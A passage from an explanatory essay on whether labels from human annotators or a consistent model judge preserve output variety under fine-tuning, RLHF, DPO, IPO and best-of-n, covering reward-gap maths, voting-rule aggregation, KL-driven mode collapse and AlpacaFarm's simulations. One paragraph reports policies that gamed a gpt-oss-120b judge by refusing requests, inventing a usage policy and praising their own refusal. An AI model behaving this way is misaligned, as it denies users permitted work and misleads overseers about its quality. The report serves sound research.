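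Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, worked out how far an imperfect learner can deviate from this. They call the sum of squared shares the collision probability, meaning the chance that two answers match. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the data's. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as its data, and a ratio of 2 means it has half the data's effective number of answers.

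Their main result is that the two collision probabilities can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the data to the model:

|C(data) − C(model)| ≤ √KL.

Here the KL divergence measures, in nats, how much worse the model predicts the data than a perfect copy would. The proof uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. A collision is a property of a pair of answers, so the gap can't exceed the total variation distance between pairs from the data and pairs from the model. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the pairs. The KL divergence for a pair is twice that for a single answer, so the gap is at most the square root of the single-answer KL divergence.

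In the four-style example, the collision probability is 0.30 for the random annotators' set and 0.94 for the consistent judge's. If each trained model predicts the styles in its own set to within 0.1 nats, the collision probability is at most 0.616 for the model trained on the annotators' picks and at least 0.625 for the model trained on the judge's. The model trained on the annotators' picks must therefore be more varied. The 0.1-nat limit is not demanding for the annotators' set, since a model that wrote all four styles equally often would be 0.11 nats away.

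The guarantee is much weaker for the full text of long answers. Small errors in predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) add up, and the bound is useless once the total reaches 1 nat. A 200-token answer reaches that total at an average error of 0.005 nats per token. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the bound gives no useful guarantee for their own experiments with computer programs.

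A model trained on limited data may be narrower or more varied than its target. Part of the error always makes the model narrower. For example, if one training run happens to overproduce tender poems and another comic ones, each model is more concentrated than the average of the two. But a model that starts out too varied can stay that way if it hasn't learned much. Skobelev and colleagues saw errors in both directions when they trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages.

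They then fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a person's age, sex, education and other traits, and asked a multiple-choice question. Each training example was one real respondent's answer, so the data resembled the set picked by random annotators. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers varied much less than people's, and the fourth was close to 1. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. The models also learned which answers people give, as well as how much those answers vary. After training on all the data, the typical distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1.

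Small amounts of data sometimes made the match to human variety worse. Qwen3.5-2B, the model that began close to human variety, rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

The programming experiment used solutions that people had submitted to coding contests, and compared programs by their structure. Fine-tuning on these solutions brought the models' median ratios closer to 1 from both sides:

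| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The starting ratio for Qwen3.5-4B is the least reliable, because only 13.5% of its outputs were valid Python before fine-tuning and the comparison left out the rest.

Fine-tuning can thus restore variety that a model has lost, as long as the training answers are varied. No judge picked the answers in these experiments, but by the same reasoning, a model trained on the consistent judge's poems should become about as narrow as those poems are. The survey results are probably close to the best case, because the right proportions are easier to learn for multiple-choice answers than for poems.

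### Picking again from the new model's answers

Developers may repeat the process, with the trained model writing the next set of candidates. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyzed this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, assuming that people's choices are noisy but based on the same underlying score for each answer. With very many candidates, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(score) and then rescales the probabilities to total 1. After t rounds, the result is the same as RLHF with β = 1/t. If tender poems start at 25% and score one point higher than the rest, they reach 48% after one round and 98% after five.

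Noise in the judge's picks doesn't prevent this. If the judge that ignores its preference a quarter of the time chooses among four poems sampled from the latest model, tender poems rise from an equal share to 58%, then 87%, then 97%. The random picks only reproduce the model's current proportions, so they slow the drift but don't reverse it.

Stable differences in taste protect variety better, but only when annotators see enough candidates. Suppose each randomly drawn annotator picks their favorite style if it is among the candidates and otherwise picks at random. Suppose also that the model starts with four styles at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its output, with riddles the rarest. With four candidates, riddles drop from 10% to 6.4% in one round and keep falling, while with sixteen they settle at about 7%.

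*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extended the theory to annotators who differ from one another. It found that without outside data, a small change in people's scores can greatly change where the loop ends up. But its model draws each annotator's deviations separately for each candidate, so it doesn't describe an annotator who likes comic poems in general.

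Mixing in a fixed set of reference answers makes the loop more stable. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a choice among K candidates when reference answers make up more than 1 − 1/K of the training data, which is 75% for four candidates. A smaller share may be enough in practice. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the case where people also come to like what they see often. If the training data contains only picked answers, whichever item has an early advantage eventually dominates, but with enough reference data the loop ends in the same place wherever it starts.

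### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have given the same candidate answers to a model judge and to individual people and compared how varied their selections were. Kirk's group measured variety under best-of-n selection, but a reward model made the selections.

The closest comparison is an experiment with images. Picbreeder was a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing among random mutations, often starting from another user's work. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt it with a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in place of the users. Each run had 2,000 sessions. The paper measured variety by choosing 100 representative images and finding the largest distance from any other image to its nearest representative. A larger distance means a more varied collection.

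| Who picks | Variety of appearance | Variety of described content |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| One model | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| One model, with 25% random actions | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| One model with 1,000 personas | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The model's collection was less varied than the human one and often had dozens of near-copies of the same shape. Replacing a quarter of its choices with random ones increased variety, but the images tended to be less sharp and refined. Giving the model ten different personalities didn't help. Giving it 1,000 increased variety further, although 10–20% of those images were meaningless patterns, which may have inflated the variety score.

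This is only suggestive evidence about language models. The Picbreeder users and the model each built on their own earlier choices, so they weren't choosing from the same candidates. Nobody trained a model on the results, either. Random choice scored as low as the model did, so low variety in this setting doesn't necessarily come from consistent preferences.

A direct test on text would be fairly easy. Zhang, Milli and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has more than 2,500 sets of candidate answers, each judged by at least ten people. Researchers could have a model judge choose an answer from each set, then sort the chosen answers by style or values. They could compare the effective number of categories with the numbers they get when one random person chooses for each prompt and when people vote.

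## What a reward model does with disagreement

When developers fine-tune a model on the answers that individual annotators picked, a minority's picks go straight into the training set. The other two methods, DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model, first turn everyone's labels into a score for each answer. Premise 3 is that human variation survives training. With these two methods, that depends on how they convert a split vote into a difference between two scores, and on how strongly training then favors the higher-scoring answer.

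### From a split vote to a gap in reward

The Bradley-Terry model gives every answer a reward r and assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Solving for the difference gives

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If 60% of labels favor the tender poem over the comic one, the gap between the reward model's scores for the two poems is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 95% favor it, the gap is about 2.94. An even split gives a gap of zero. So the more people disagree, the closer together the two scores are.

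This gap then enters the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π*, which is proportional to the starting policy times exp(reward/β). *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. The objective for a policy π can be rearranged into −β × KL(π from π*) plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

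Putting the two formulas together, the odds of a tender poem after training are

starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

The exponent 1/β strongly affects the share of tender poems after training. The table shows this share for a model that starts by writing the two styles equally often.

| Labels favoring tender | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
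| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | 90% | 99.998% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 99.7% | practically 100% |

At β = 1, the trained model reproduces the split in the labels exactly, so premise 3 holds fully. At β = 0.1, a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split both produce a model that writes almost only tender poems. Comic poems keep at least a tenth of the output only if fewer than about 55.5% of labels favor the tender ones. At β = 0.01, that limit is about 50.6%.

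The 75% row also applies to a perfectly consistent judge after developers flip a quarter of its labels at random, as AlpacaFarm's designers did. After the flips, a quarter of the poems would still be comic with β at 1, but only about one in 59,000 would be with β at 0.1.

### How hard training pushes

Only the gap divided by β affects the policy, so doubling all of the reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β. The β in these examples therefore has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores, which makes it hard to say which column of the table describes a real training run.

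Developers sometimes adjust β during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence. A controller raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. The lecture also shows a training run with no KL penalty (β = 0).

A fixed KL target can undo the protection that disagreement gives. Suppose the target is 0.3 nats and the model writes only birthday poems, half of them tender at first. The policy reaches the target when about 87% of the poems are tender. This holds whether 60% or 95% of annotators preferred the tender poems, because the controller lowers β until the policy reaches the target.

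Real training covers many prompts with a single β, so disagreement still affects the result. If half the prompts have a 60–40 split and the other half a 95–5 split, the same average target gives the leading style about 62% on the contested prompts and 97% on the lopsided ones. Most of the allowed movement happens on prompts where people agree. A consistent judge would make every prompt look equally lopsided, and consistent labels can narrow output in this way. The narrowing comes from the loss of differences between prompts, not from the total amount of disagreement.

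### When every label agrees

A judge that always picks the tender poem gives p = 1, which makes ln(p/(1 − p)) infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy then never writes a comic poem, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty has less effect the closer the labels are to unanimous.

DPO is especially exposed to this. Its loss for a labelled pair always falls when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser, so it never reaches a minimum. A separate reward model offers some accidental protection because developers regularize it, and its scores stay finite even when an infinite gap would fit the labels best. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to keeping an RLHF policy near its starting point, and that DPO loses it by skipping the reward model.

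A demonstration of the problem used three abstract options and one recorded comparison for each pair. The first option won both of its comparisons, and DPO converged on always choosing it at every penalty strength tested. DPO also pushes the probability of an option that never wins towards zero. This is a concern for rare styles, such as riddles, which may appear in only a few comparisons and lose them all. However, these were toy problems without text, and a real DPO run usually stops long before it converges.

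Human labels can look unanimous too. If 80% of people prefer the tender poem and three people label the pair, all three agree 52% of the time. With one label per pair, the observed share is always 0% or 100%. The disagreement then shows up only across pairs, when the tender poem wins for one friend's birthday and the comic one wins for another's. These pairs will push a policy that generalizes from both toward each kind of poem. With a consistent judge, every pair pushes the policy in the same direction, so premise 4 probably has its best theoretical support in DPO.

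One remedy is to train on soft labels, which record a probability instead of a winner. For a soft label q and a reward gap d, the loss is

−q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln σ(−d),

where σ is the function that turns a gap into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = q. A label of 0.6 therefore calls for a gap of 0.41 and no more. The same loss works for DPO, with β times the change in the policy's log odds in place of d. Developers can take q from the share of several annotators or from a judge's own probabilities, but a judge that has reasoned its way to a verdict is usually close to certain. At q = 0.99 the gap is already 4.6, larger than the gap from a 95–5 split among people.

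Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO). It uses the probability that people prefer an answer directly, without converting it to log odds, so the reward can't become infinite. For two styles that start out equally common, the reward gap is p − 0.5. If annotators unanimously prefer tender poems, 62% of the model's poems are tender at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. If they split 60–40 in favor of tender poems, the shares are 52% and 73%.

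IPO keeps the penalty working, but a weak penalty still lets one style dominate. At β = 0.01, the 60–40 split leaves fewer than one comic poem in 20,000. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result also depends on the candidates being compared. Suppose people prefer tender to comic poems 75% of the time, and everyone prefers either to gibberish. If 90% of the candidates are gibberish, tender and comic poems both win nearly all their comparisons, and the IPO gap between them is only 0.025. If all the candidates are tender or comic, the gap is 0.25. At β = 0.1, this change in candidates raises the share of tender poems from 56% to 92%, even though people's preferences are the same.

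A better starting model produces less gibberish, so later rounds of training separate the good styles more sharply. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated rounds of IPO can make a model collapse towards a single answer when preferences form a strong consistent ranking, or oscillate when they form a cycle. They find similar behavior for DPO. They also prove that the process stays stable under some settings.

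### Pooled labels work like an election

With more than two styles, the reward model has to fit all the comparisons at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the model does when its input leaves out something that affects people's choices, which they call hidden context. This could be which annotator gave the label, what the annotator had in mind, or which instructions they were following.

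A reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the other candidates. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that takes a few lines. When training loss is lowest, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the answer's reward, so the rewards must put the answers in the same order as the actual win rates do. The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

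This voting rule can produce odd results. Suppose 60% of annotators rank tender poems first, comic poems second and riddles last. The other 40% rank comic poems first, riddles second and tender poems last.

| | Wins against tender | Wins against comic | Wins against riddle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Comic | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Riddle | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

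Tender poems beat each of the other styles head to head, but comic poems have the highest average win rate and so get the highest reward. If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to these numbers and start from an equal mix of styles, a policy trained with β at 0.1 writes comic poems 95% of the time. If riddles were left out, the same annotators' preferences would produce a policy that writes tender poems 98% of the time. Voting theorists call an option that wins every head-to-head contest a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose this winner among the known faults that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

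The result also depends on the share of riddles among the candidates, with comic poems coming out ahead whenever that share is more than a fifth. Since a language model generates the candidates, the share reflects what the model tends to write as well as anything people want. Halpern and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which adding paraphrases of one answer can change the rewards of all the others.

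Comic poems win here because nobody ranks them last. Halpern and colleagues say this rewards broad acceptability, and note the old criticism that it favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. If the criticism is right, disagreement among the people who supply the labels could itself make a model's output bland. A judge with eccentric but consistent taste might make the output equally narrow but less bland.

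Pooling also hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer to read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The minority who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but each of their labels counts the same as anyone else's, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The Borda ranking matches average benefit in some cases, such as when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every answer, which fairly describes careless annotators but not annotators split into two camps.

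The standard reward model can't distinguish those two groups because it doesn't use information about who gave each label. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator are enough to distinguish them under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects remove the disagreement before training by replacing the individual labels with a majority vote. The reward model then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example above, tender poems would come first. But with enough voters, every contest would also look unanimous, making the human labels as deterministic as any judge's.

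Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model can be designed to keep some information about disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They trained such a model on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without marking which was which. The answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone. The predicted ranges therefore revealed the hidden difference in instructions, which an ordinary reward model would have discarded.

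### What the starting model contributes

The two-style examples so far assumed a starting model that produces both styles equally often. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a skewed starting model. The formula multiplies the odds from the labels by the odds from the starting model, so the skew keeps the trained model from matching people's preferences, even with a perfect reward model and β = 1. If the starting model writes tender poems 10% of the time and 60% of people prefer them, the trained model writes them 14% of the time. If the starting model writes them 1% of the time, the trained model writes them 1.5% of the time.

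Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version preference collapse, where the trained model practically ignores a group's preferences. This can happen even to a majority, as in the last example, where 60% of people prefer tender poems but the model almost never writes them. Lowering β makes tender poems more common at first, but then nearly eliminates the other style. If tender poems start at a 10% share, the two styles are equally common at β ≈ 0.18, and tender poems pass 99.9% before β falls to 0.04.

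The researchers looked for skewed starting points in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled two answers to each prompt and compared how likely the model was to write each. One answer was usually far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. This looks like strong evidence of preference collapse, but I am wary of reading it as evidence about styles.

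The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks rapidly with length, as Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest. A particular long comic poem can be a billion times less likely than a particular short tender one, even if the model writes the two styles equally often, because there are many more possible long poems.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward), regardless of the starting model. When the bonus covered all possible text, OPT-1.3B produced gibberish, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish and the bonus rewards spreading probability over them. A revised version applies the bonus only to text that is reasonably likely under the starting model. It reduced the divergence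 between the policies' preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

That result doesn't show that the output became more varied. In every Llama-2-7B setting that Xiao and colleagues report, their method gave lower entropy than ordinary RLHF with the same β. The answers also became much longer, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

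### Whether a KL penalty can preserve variety

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to keep a model's output varied. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* seems to support this by proving that the penalty prevents "mode collapse", in the sense that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero.

 

The guarantee in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) is correct but weak. With a 95–5 split and β = 0.1, the probability of a comic poem is above zero, but only about one in six trillion.

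GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the loss of variety usually follows from the training objective itself, so better optimization or more data won't prevent it. If two answers start out equally likely, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

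If two answers have the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the starting model, at any β. Equal rewards are common when a program checks the answers and gives every correct one a score of 1. A correct but unusual solution then never becomes more likely relative to a correct and familiar one. For birthday poems, a judge with no preference between styles would preserve the starting model's mix but could not make it more varied.

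*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to maximizing average reward, which favors the single best outcome. The KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads the model to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

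Researchers disagree about how much depends on the type of penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which concerns training on automatically checked answers, argues that other measures of distance from the starting model are a neglected way to protect variety. GX-Chen and colleagues reply in effect that the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more. They analyze the main alternative, the forward KL divergence, which swaps the two distributions in the formula. Their solution gives each answer a probability of

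β × starting probability / (Λ − reward),

where Λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two styles of poem at β = 0.1, this leaves 11% comic poems after a 60–40 split, compared with 1.7% under the usual penalty. After a 95–5 split it leaves 1.7%, compared with one in six trillion. The type of penalty therefore makes a large difference in this example, although comic poems still become rare as β approaches zero.

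GX-Chen and colleagues suggest changing the rewards instead. Their method sets a threshold for a good answer and picks one good answer, z, as an anchor. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

reward(z) + β × ln(starting probability of z / starting probability of y).

The added term exactly cancels the starting model's preference for z, so all good answers end up equally likely. They report more varied output without a loss of quality, both for language models and for models that design molecules. Making every good poem equally likely would not give each style an equal share, since a style with more good poems would still take up more of the output. The threshold also means that whoever does the scoring has a lot of influence over the output. If a judge rated comic poems just below the threshold instead of just above it, they would go from being as likely as the tender ones to being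 left out almost entirely.

### One scorer, whoever gave the labels

During reinforcement learning, one reward model does all the scoring. It gives the same prompt and poem the same score every time, whether it was trained on labels from one judge or a thousand people. Replacing the people with a judge therefore changes the scores the reward model learns to give, but not its consistency. Developers can instead combine several reward models or build the spread of scores into the reward, but the standard method does neither.

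This is clearest in best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores. If every tender poem scores slightly higher than every comic one, a tender poem is selected whenever the candidates include one. With four candidates drawn from an even mix of the two styles, that happens 94% of the time, whether 51% or 95% of annotators preferred the tender style.

Real scores also vary within a style, so human disagreement can still affect which poems win. Suppose the scores in each style follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average gap is the 0.41 from a 60–40 split. The best comic poem then beats the best tender one in about 33% of best-of-16 contests. With the 2.94 gap from a 95–5 split, it wins about 0.1%. In this example, labels from divided people would lead to a far more varied training set than labels from a consistent judge.

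The same variation gives no protection under the exact KL formula, because it multiplies each style's total probability by the same factor. The odds between the two styles remain 58 to 1 at β = 0.1. Whether a policy's output still reflects human disagreement therefore depends on how developers use the reward model's scores. A policy whose training stops well short of the optimum may keep much more variety than the formula predicts.

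A single reward model can still support variety across prompts, because it scores the poem and prompt together. If the prompts describe the friend's year, the reward model can learn when people want each style. Otherwise, strong optimization produces tender poems for nearly everyone, even though preferences are split 60–40.

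## What the AlpacaFarm simulated annotators showed

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford (2023) built model judges to stand in for human annotators, so that researchers could test training methods without paying people for every label. They varied how much the training labels disagreed and recorded the effect on the trained models. A single consistent judge was a poor substitute for human annotators, because models trained on its labels kept improving under heavy optimization, while models trained on human labels eventually got worse.

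The judges were GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003), all long out of date. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the whole experiment with recent judges, although later papers have tested parts of it.

### The single judge and the pool of 13

Every run began with the same model, a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B that Dubois and colleagues had fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. This model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and both crowdworkers and model judges labelled the pairs. The researchers trained models on the different sets of labels using several methods, including best-of-n selection with a reward model and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They scored each trained model by its win rate, which is how often a labeller preferred its answers to Davinci003's on 805 test instructions.

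The simplest judge was GPT-4 with one fixed prompt at temperature zero. It matched the majority of human annotators about 65% of the time, while a typical person matched the majority of the others 66% of the time, so by that standard it could already replace a person. But Dubois and colleagues also wanted the simulated labels to vary as much as human ones, so they added two kinds of variation.

AlpacaFarm used a pool of 13 simulated annotators to imitate disagreement between people. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003. Their prompts differed in format, in the number of worked examples, and in the number of pairs the model labelled at once. All 13 ran at temperature 1, so the same simulated annotator could also change its verdict from one run to the next. Only two were told to have a particular preference, one for long answers and the other for short ones. Most of the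 disagreement in the pool came from differences between the three underlying models.

To imitate how people disagree with themselves, the researchers flipped 25% of the pool's labels at random. They did this by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, half of which matched the original label. This also halved the cost of labelling.

### How much the labels varied

To compare these sources of labels, Dubois and colleagues took four labels for the same pair, set one aside, and checked whether it differed from the majority of the other three. They call the average rate of disagreement the variance, though it isn't the usual statistical variance. The four human labels came from four different annotators, while those for a judge or pool came from repeated runs.

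| Source of labels | Variance | Split that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 judge | 0.10 | 92–8 |
| Pool of 13 | 0.26 | 80–20 |
| People | 0.35 | 73–27 |
| Pool of 13 with 25% flips | 0.43 | 65–35 |

The last column assumes that every pair divides the labellers in the same proportions. With an 80–20 split, for example, the majority of three labels matches the more popular answer 89.6% of the time, so a fourth label differs from that majority with probability 0.896 × 0.2 + 0.104 × 0.8, or 0.26. Flipping a quarter of the labels turns an 80–20 split into 65–35, for which the same calculation gives 0.43, matching the measured value.

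These figures support premise 1 more directly than the toxicity guesses did, because they concern choices between two answers. People's labels varied about three and a half times as much as the single judge's.

The exact size of the gap is less certain. The documentation for *AlpacaEval*, an evaluation tool that shares code with AlpacaFarm, gives the same kind of measure for more judges. People scored 0.34, *AlpacaEval*'s own GPT-4 judge 0.15, and a judge based on Llama 3 70B 0.08. AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 judge scored 0.19 there, almost twice the figure in the original paper. According to the documentation, a judge at temperature zero still scores above zero because the order of the two answers changes between runs, and the order of the pairs in a batch can change too.

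A judge can also have the same variance as people without labelling like them. In the *AlpacaEval* results, a ChatGPT judge had a variance of 0.34, the same as people, but it matched the human majority only 57% of the time, compared with 66% for a person. A rule that always picks the longer answer has zero variance, yet it matched the majority 62% of the time, more often than the ChatGPT judge.

The measure also doesn't separate error from taste. The coin-flippers and the two camps from the earlier 60–40 example would both score 0.47. If Dubois and colleagues had flipped a quarter of the single GPT-4 judge's labels, the judge would still have had only one set of tastes, but its variance would have risen to roughly 0.37, which is closer to the human figure than the noisy pool's 0.43 is.

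### When more optimization makes the answers worse

A reward model only approximates the preferences that produced its labels. Training the policy to score higher usually improves its answers at first. Later, it may lead to over-optimization, in which the policy produces answers that the reward model overrates, and quality falls while the score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

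gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain rises until d reaches a/(2b) and then falls. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more labels led to better gold scores.

Dubois and colleagues found that, with human labels, PPO and best-of-n selection both improved the win rate up to a point and then reduced it. Labels from the noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators produced the same rise and fall. With the single GPT-4 judge, win rates kept rising as optimization increased. A researcher using only that judge would have concluded that best-of-1024 was much better than PPO, although PPO was better with human labels.

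Each set of models also had its own evaluator. People evaluated the models trained on human labels, the pool without flips evaluated those trained on the noisy pool's labels, and the single GPT-4 judge evaluated those trained on its own labels. The absence of over-optimization in the last case therefore shows only that the answers kept improving by GPT-4's judgment, and people might not have agreed.

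Dubois and colleagues tested the two sources of variation in the noisy pool separately, using best-of-n selection with up to 1,024 candidates, and found that they had very different effects.

| Labels | Over-optimization without flips | Over-optimization with 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 judge | None | Present |
| Pool of 13 | None | Strongest |

Over-optimization came mostly from the flipped labels. Thirteen annotators who disagreed with each other produced none when their labels weren't flipped, even though their variance was more than twice the single judge's.

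The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that caused over-optimization. They were trying to reproduce the pattern they had seen with human labels, so the rate isn't an estimate of how often people contradict themselves. The result shows that random errors could explain the human pattern, but it doesn't establish that they do.

### Why random flips do this

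Flipping a quarter of the labels moves each preference split halfway to 50–50, so a reward model needs about four times as many labels to learn the same preference. By this estimate, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy labels were equivalent to about 2,500 clean ones. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Their models and data were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that AlpacaFarm's reward models could still learn something from the noisy labels.

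Later measurements also show that random labels make reward models less accurate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on preference labels with several grades, replacing half the labels with random ones reduced average accuracy on the RewardBench test from 84.3% to 75.7%. Accuracy fell less on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

A less accurate reward model doesn't have to make quality fall, however. Gao and colleagues show that if a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, then choosing higher scores still raises the expected quality. The gain is only smaller, by the factor

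variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

Quality can fall only if the errors are of a worse kind, such as errors concentrated in the unusual answers that heavy optimization finds.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), the closest follow-up to the flip experiment, supports this explanation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues used AlpacaFarm's human-trained reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller reward models on its labels, with and without 25% of them flipped. They found that without flips, over-optimization under best-of-n was hard to see even with up to 12,500 candidates, although some individual reward models did show it.

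They also trained five reward models on identical labels, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. With flipped labels, the five disagreed much more from the beginning. Giving each answer the lowest of its five scores eliminated over-optimization under best-of-n selection, but using the average did not when the labels were noisy. At least part of the damage therefore came from errors specific to one reward model, since a real preference among annotators, such as a taste for comic poems, should show up in all five.

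Over-optimization doesn't require noise, though. Gao and colleagues' gold model always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the winner, and policies trained against the smaller reward models still over-optimized. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result with a recent judge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored answers at temperature zero, and smaller judges learned to predict its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first, and policies trained against them over-optimized.

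Training against small judges that reasoned before scoring produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly, but some of them had learned to trick it by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and then praising their own refusal. AlpacaFarm's steadily rising win rates under the GPT-4 judge therefore don't guarantee that a consistent judge is safe to optimize against. The GPT-4 judge may miss the same flaws as the reward model, or training may have stopped too soon for the problem to appear.

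### Which labels produced the best model

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to evaluate models trained on the different labels. The same kind of evaluator judged every model's answers, so the win rates are comparable.

| Model | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on the single GPT-4 judge's labels | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
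| PPO on the noisy pool's labels | 43% |

With 805 test instructions, each figure has a standard error of just under 2 percentage points. The lead of the single judge's model over the noisy pool's model is therefore unlikely to be chance, while the noisy pool's model is indistinguishable from the starting model. In the simulation, training with the noisy pool had appeared to help, raising the win rate from 37% to 47%.

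Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. The noisy pool was the more faithful simulator because it reproduced over-optimization and ranked the training methods in nearly the same order as human labels did, but training on its labels produced a worse model. They recommend the noisy pool for choosing a method and a single consistent judge for training a model that people will use.

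The trade-off applies to noise that researchers added to a simulation and can't be generalized to human disagreement. People's labels varied far more than the single judge's, with a variance of 0.35 against 0.10, yet the model trained on them performed best. If variance itself were harmful, that model should have performed worse than the one trained on the judge's labels. The experiment can't separate two possible explanations. Much of the human variation may have carried information that random noise lacks, or the human-trained model may have had an advantage because people recruited in the same way supplied both the training labels and the final judgments.

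### What this implies for output variety

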